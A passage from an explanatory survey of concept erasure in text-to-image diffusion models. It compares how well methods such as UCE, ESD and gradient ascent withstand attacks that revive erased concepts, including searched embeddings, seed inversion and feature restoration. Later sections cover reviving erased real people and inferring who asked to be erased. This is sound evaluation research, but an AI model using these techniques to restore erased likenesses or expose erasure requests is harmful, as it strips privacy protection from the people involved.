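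$$\theta_{edit} = \theta - \alpha\,(\theta_{tuned} - \theta)$$

With the strength used here, $\alpha = 1.75$, a weight that rose from 1.0 to 1.2 in the copy becomes 1.0 − 1.75 × 0.2 = 0.65 in the edited model.

Two of the tests search for an input that makes the model depict the target again. One looks for an embedding that matches example pictures of the target, and the other for words to add to a prompt. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the target and things that had not been erased.

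| Method | Ordinary prompts | Searched embedding | Searched prompt | Unrelated concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 52.2% |

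The seven methods perform almost equally well under ordinary prompts, but they differ widely when tested with an embedding found by search. The people UCE was meant to remove reappear in nearly three quarters of the images, compared with 0.6% for gradient ascent. The standard deviations are about 3 percentage points or less, so chance can't explain the gap.

The methods that resist best also do the most damage to unrelated pictures. The classifier recognised only 52.2% of pictures of unrelated things after gradient ascent, compared with 75.0% after UCE. This general damage can't fully explain why the model fails to draw the target, because about half of the unrelated pictures were still recognisable, while almost none of the target's were.

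The edits also differ in what replaces the target. As Lu, Kriplani and colleagues strengthened each edit, gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to produce one consistent substitute, while both versions of ESD produced varied pictures. This fits the two accounts, although the researchers acknowledge that avoidance can also produce the same substitute every time, as with UCE, where a developer can choose the anchor. Their tests used a blank prompt as the anchor, so the results might differ for an edit that turns a celebrity into "a person".

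### Giving the model part of the picture

Other tests supply visual context instead of an unusual input. In one, the original model draws the target for the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps and the edited model finishes the picture. In another, the edited model fills in a blank square in the middle of a finished picture.

| Method | Target recognised, finished from step 5 | Target recognised, finished from step 10 | CLIP score inside the filled square |
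|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.0% | 78.0% | 29.5 |
| UCE | 42.7% | 62.1% | 26.9 |
| ESD-x | 37.8% | 54.8% | 26.8 |
| RECE | 36.5% | 45.4% | 26.3 |
| ESD-u | 32.5% | 36.9% | 23.9 |
| STEREO | 3.2% | 21.2% | 22.7 |
| Task Vector | 2.4% | 6.1% | 25.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.1% | 3.2% | 24.8 |

The methods rank differently from test to test, so a developer who ran only one test might pick the wrong method. RECE resisted searched prompts better than ESD-u did, but it finishes a half-drawn target more often. STEREO and Task Vector performed equally against searched embeddings, but after ten steps STEREO brings the target back in 21.2% of pictures and Task Vector in 6.1%. STEREO does better on the blank-square test, where its filling resembles the target least of all the methods, while Task Vector could still restore a recognisable part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*.

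The classifier's results on the filled pictures are much less useful. It recognised the target in 61.7% to 69.1% of them, whichever method had edited the model, but the blank square covers only 19% of the picture, so most of what it classified was unchanged. The CLIP scores in the table avoid this problem because they cover only the square. They vary between pictures, though, with standard deviations of around 3, so differences of a point or two mean little.

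Having a model finish a half-drawn picture might be a fairer test for people than for objects. The early steps already give a church the shape that makes it a church. In a portrait, they fix little more than the pose and outline, according to the MACE study, and the face comes later. A model that turned such an outline into one particular actor would have to supply the face itself. This study did not include that test.

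A further test adds random noise back after every step, so that generation strays further from its usual path, and keeps whichever of 24 attempts CLIP scores highest. It supplies no picture or special words. The target appeared in 30.7% of pictures for ESD-x, 27.7% for ESD-u, 21.9% for UCE and 2.7% for gradient ascent.

Much of the effect could come from making 24 attempts. Against ESD-u, ordinary prompts succeed 1% of the time, which would give a 21% chance of at least one success in 24 independent attempts. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues also sketch a proof that added noise makes the chance of drawing the target greater than zero. This is a weak conclusion, because random noise gives every possible picture some chance of appearing, and the proof assumes that traces of the target remain.

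An editing method may not fit neatly into either avoidance, which suppresses a concept, or destruction, which removes it. STEREO and Task Vector appear to destroy a concept when the tester searches for an input that brings it back, but less so when the tester supplies part of a picture. In one published example, adding noise brought back a church in models edited with gradient ascent and with STEREO, although both input searches had failed.

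### Why a name can fail while the face remains

UCE is the least resistant of the methods to a searched embedding, although it withstood later training best. Both results can hold because later training uses ordinary captions, which refer to the target by name, and UCE has redirected that name. But a search can use embeddings that no ordinary caption would produce.

In the two-dimensional example of UCE, the edit that gave the neighbour equal weight moved the name away from the target's original output of (1, 0), but another embedding still produced that output. If the developer gives the neighbour no protection, the formula produces a different matrix:

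$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first number of the output is now 0 for every input, so no embedding can produce (1, 0) or the neighbour's original output of (0.8, 0.6). This small example shows the same trade-off as the tests. Edits that preserve people who resemble the target tend to leave some inputs that can still produce the target, and blocking all of those inputs also removes the people who resemble the target.

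A matching embedding is harder to find in a real model, because it has to work for all 32 key and value matrices at once. An exact match will rarely exist, but the 71.2% figure suggests that an approximate one is often good enough.

Editing a cross-attention matrix leaves the rest of the network unchanged, even if no embedding can get around the edit. If the vector (1, 0) reached the next layer by another route, that layer would process it as it did before the edit. ESD-u and gradient ascent also change layers outside cross-attention, which is probably why they work better when a tester finds a new input.

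### Rebuilding a picture from its starting noise

Every generated picture starts from random noise, called the seed. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) used pictures of an erased concept and their captions to calculate a seed from which the edited model would rebuild each picture. They tested nine erasure methods and six concepts, none of them a named person: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench.

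All the methods failed the test. The edited models rebuilt the pictures with an average score of at least 25 decibels on a standard similarity scale, which corresponds to a typical error of about 6% of the full brightness range or less.

A successful reconstruction would mean little if it needed a freakish seed that ordinary use would never produce. The researchers therefore measured how typical each seed was, using its negative log-likelihood:

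$$\text{NLL}(z) = \frac{d}{2}\ln(2\pi) + \frac{1}{2}\lVert z \rVert^2$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in the seed, which is 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. For random noise the score is about 23,250, give or take 90, and a seed is unusual if its score is far above or below that. A seed of all zeros has the best possible score, about 15,000, but it gives a poor picture because the model wasn't trained on anything like it.

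They then compared the seeds for the erased concept with the seeds for everyday photographs:

$$\text{relative distance} = \frac{\text{distance of the erased concept's scores from those of random noise}}{\text{distance of the everyday photographs' scores from those of random noise}}$$

This ratio would be large if erasure had moved the concept to a low-probability region of the model. The highest value in the study was 2.49, for parachutes after ESD, and many edited models scored about the same as the unedited one.

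Rusanovsky and colleagues also found that one picture can have many seeds. For five pictures of each concept, they obtained at least ten clearly different seeds, all of which rebuilt the picture reasonably well. Blocking a single seed would therefore provide very little protection.

This evidence is limited by how much information a seed can carry. A seed contains 16,384 numbers, exactly as many as the compressed picture that the model produces from it. A seed calculated from a photograph could therefore hold nearly the whole photograph in scrambled form, and a model might unscramble it even if it retained no information about what churches look like.

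The researchers tested this by cutting a picture of a church into small squares and shuffling them. The model that had lost churches also rebuilt the jumble, but much less accurately, at 15 decibels, or an error of about 18%. The jumble's seed was also less typical, scoring about 23,890 compared with 23,050 for the intact church. By the figures above, the jumble's seed is about seven standard deviations from ordinary noise and the church's is about two. So the method doesn't rebuild everything equally well, and the model is somewhat biased toward pictures that look like photographs.

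That preference needn't depend on training on churches, however. A model trained on thousands of other buildings might also rebuild a church better than it rebuilds a jumble. Testing a model trained without churches would settle this, but the study doesn't include one. It also defines memory as the ability to generate a picture from a likely seed, whether or not the picture was in the training data, so a model could "remember" a person who never appeared in that data.

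### The same targets through words, embeddings and noise

Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) compare several of these inputs in *M-ErasureBench*. They erased ten everyday categories, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, with ESD, UCE and Receler, then used an object detector to check each picture for the target. The table separates embeddings and seeds calculated with the edited model from those calculated with the original model, because a person could calculate the latter without access to the edited weights.

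| What the model received | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Searched prompts | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embedding from the edited model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Embedding from the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Seed from the edited model, blank prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Seed from the original model, blank prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |

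The unedited model produced the target in 96.1% of pictures under ordinary prompts, so a seed from the edited model undoes almost all of the erasure. Receler's training against searched prompts protects against those prompts and partly against embeddings, but not against seeds, which contain no words.

With a seed from the edited model, the target returned in more than 92% of pictures when the prompt was empty, but the rate fell as low as just over 50% when the prompt named the target. Naming the erased object made it less likely to appear because the name triggers the edit. Without the name, a model edited with UCE behaves almost like the original, which probably explains why a seed from the original model works just as well on it.

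Weng and colleagues also propose a defence, IRECE. Partway through generation, it finds the region where the target is forming and replaces that region with fresh noise. For seeds from the edited model, this lowered the rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE, and from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler.

IRECE doesn't change any weights, so the model is just as capable of drawing an airplane as before. It only destroys part of what the seed supplied, and in many cases the airplane then doesn't appear. Much of the object that returns in the test must therefore have come from the seed. Like activation steering, IRECE protects only a service whose operator controls the software.

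### Restoring a few internal features

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to bring erased targets back with far less than the thousands of numbers a seed supplies. Their test, SAE-Audit, uses sparse autoencoders trained only on the original model.

For each target, they compared prompts that described the same scene with one change, such as a cat in place of a dog. They looked for features that responded to the cat in the original model and responded less after the edit. During generation, they added a mixture of 30 such features to the edited model's internal vectors. They used the same mixture for every scene and did not change the weights or the prompt.

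The tests covered six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 13 targets: four objects, four artistic styles, four characters or logos, and nudity. Again, none of the targets was a real person. The table shows how often an automatic detector found the target in some of these tests. The detector never found it before the features were added.

| Target | UCE | MACE | ESD-x | ESD-u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
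| Cat | 76% | 62% | 74% | 10% |
| Bicycle | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fire hydrant | 92% | 56% | 69% | 18% |
| Seurat's style | 78% | 91% | 94% | 55% |
| Spider-Man | 55% | 3% | 24% | 4% |
| Pikachu | 0% | 6% | 9% | 3% |

A target counted as recovered if the chosen features beat random ones by at least 20 percentage points and passed a statistical test. Across the whole study, this happened in 40 of 67 combinations of target and method. Objects and nudity were recovered in 26 of 28 combinations, but styles, characters and logos in only 14 of 39.

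These percentages are probably too high. Shi and colleagues ran every combination with two ways of choosing where to add the features, and the table gives the better result. They also made some design choices after seeing test results, and they call this part of the study exploratory. When they fixed every choice in advance and generated new pictures of cats with the UCE model, the detector found a cat in only 7 of 48 (15%), far below 76% and short of their own 20-point threshold.

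A detector can also report an object when the picture shows only part of it. Some of the pictures contained cat fur but no cat, and in many of the bicycle pictures repeated frames crowded out the person requested in the prompt. Three human raters' assessment of one sample from the UCE model was more encouraging. They found a recognisable cat in the right scene in 10 of 20 pictures, compared with 1 of 20 with random features.

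### Whether the test supplies what it finds

The obvious objection to SAE-Audit is that the test itself introduces the cat. Both the features and their strengths come from the original model, which could draw cats. If adding them to the edited model produces a cat, the edited model might have retained the concept, or the added features might have supplied it.

As a partial check on this, Shi and colleagues repeated each test with the same strengths added to randomly chosen features. In the combinations shown above, these brought back the target in at most 4% of pictures, so a disturbance of that kind isn't enough to produce a cat, and the choice of features matters. There were exceptions, such as SDErasure, after which random features brought bicycles back in 44% of pictures. Features that belonged to a different target did hardly any better than random ones, bringing back the erased target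 in an average of 4% of pictures, compared with 40% for the right features.

Random features carry no information about cats, so the control shows only that the right features have a specific effect. They would have that effect whether the model had retained the concept or the features supplied it. Another check suggests that the features supplied it, because they could produce the target even when the prompt didn't mention it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures how a model responds to a supplied direction, not how much the model had retained. A better control would add the cat features to a model that had never learned about cats, though that model might represent things differently, and the features might then have no meaning in it.

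The small size of the intervention is still evidence that the edited model kept much of its ability to draw cats. Thirty features in a fixed mixture can't specify the pose, lighting and fur of a different cat in every scene, so the rest of the model must be producing those details. Some of the same abilities are also used to draw dogs and foxes, and no edit aimed at cats should remove them. For a person, the equivalent would be the ability to draw faces in general.

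The 0% revival rate for Pikachu after UCE doesn't show that the model had lost the character, because UCE leaves most of the network unchanged and the 30 features used in the attempt may have been the wrong ones. In a separate test on cats, selecting features with a rule from SAeUron brought back 21 of 48 cats, while the researchers' own rule brought back 8. A successful revival is therefore stronger evidence that a target was only suppressed than a failed revival is that it was removed.

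Cats and fire hydrants returned much less often after ESD-u than after ESD-x. This fits the idea that an edit must change the layers that draw an object if it is to do more than block the object's name. But bicycles returned every time after ESD-u, so changing those layers does not guarantee removal.

There is little evidence from newer models. A small trial on FLUX.1 schnell tested whether the English springer, a dog breed, could be revived. The detector found the breed in 11 of 48 pictures with the chosen features and in 8 of 48 with random ones.

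### Tests with real people

The studies described so far cover objects, styles, characters and nudity, but other tests that leave the weights unchanged have included real people. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) brought back two erased actors after each of seven erasure methods. They also found that this kind of search works much worse for things the training data barely covers.

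That last finding matters for faces because an embedding can hold a lot of information. Arc2Face can draw almost anyone from 512 numbers, and an embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768. A long enough search might therefore find an embedding that produces a face the model never learned. The poor results for unfamiliar things suggest that this wouldn't work very well, at least in a model built to take text as input. A useful test would run the same search for an erased celebrity and for a private individual who was never in the training data. If the search recovered the celebrity far more often, the difference would be a fair measure of how much of the celebrity the edit had left in the model.

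*TINA+* (2026) extends the tests without text to the celebrities Taylor Swift, Elon Musk and Adam Lambert. It supplies 50 pictures of each person generated by the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, all of which the GIPHY detector had recognised. These pictures have an advantage over photographs because the original model could certainly produce them. Using them also means the test starts from portraits in which the likeness is already complete.

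VisualErase has the best result on this test. Under three of the seven attacks, the detector still reported Swift in a few pictures, but Xiang and colleagues inspected them, found that none resembled her, and counted the hits as detector errors. They were judging their own method, and other viewers might disagree. Still, the result fits the evidence from M-ErasureBench, because VisualErase also trains the model on blank prompts, where edits aimed at a name are weakest.

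Farashah and colleagues checked whether faces had disappeared when they erased up to ten celebrities at once. With UCE, more than 98% of the pictures still contained a face, and with their own method, TEA, at least 96.8% did. The low recognition rates for these two methods therefore mean that the faces had changed. They then ran two searches with full access to the models from which they had erased ten celebrities. Two other methods that alter the text encoder, AdvUnlearn and DES, withstood these searches about as well as TEA did, but preserved fewer of the other people.

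None of this establishes removal for any real person. VisualErase comes closest, with one singer and seven attacks, and an eighth attack might succeed.

### Working out who asked to be erased

An edited model may also reveal the names of the people its developer tried to remove. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* that someone with both the original and edited weights can often work out exactly what the developer erased. Their method, TRACER, needs no pictures. It compares the two sets of weights and finds which words from a long list best explain the difference.

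This is possible because a method like UCE limits its effect on other people by changing the matrices mainly along the directions that correspond to the erased names. The more carefully a developer protects other people, the more clearly the change may reveal who was erased.

Deng and colleagues tested TRACER on objects, using a standard list of 1,000 candidates. They counted an answer as correct only if it included every erased object and nothing else. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 edited with UCE, TRACER was correct every time, whether the developer had erased one object or 20. It was also correct every time for MACE with up to ten objects and for ESD with one or three, but its accuracy for ESD fell to 94% with five. For FLUX.1 edited with EraseAnything, it correctly identified every set of one or three erased objects.

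After UCE had erased five objects, comparing the two models' pictures found 36.6% of them, even when the number of erased objects was supplied. TRACER, which takes seconds, found them all.

The main tests don't include people. Names could be harder, because they usually span several words and different people's names often have words in common. Someone would also need a list that included the right names, though Deng and colleagues describe a version that builds phrases of up to three words. Lists of celebrities are easy to find, but a developer would have no reason to list a private individual whom the original model couldn't draw by name.

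Deng and colleagues give the example of a company that erases a few people to protect their privacy. Anyone can see that the original model draws those people, but not that they asked for protection. The edited weights could reveal this, which might be sensitive, for instance if the person had been the victim of deepfakes. An attacker would then also know whose likeness to try to recover.

A company can prevent anyone from comparing the edited weights with the originals by keeping either set private. It can't do this if it publishes an edited copy of Stable Diffusion or FLUX.1, because the original weights are already public. Activation steering doesn't change the weights, but users of a published model can simply leave it out. They can't do that with an edit to the weights, which may disclose who asked for it.
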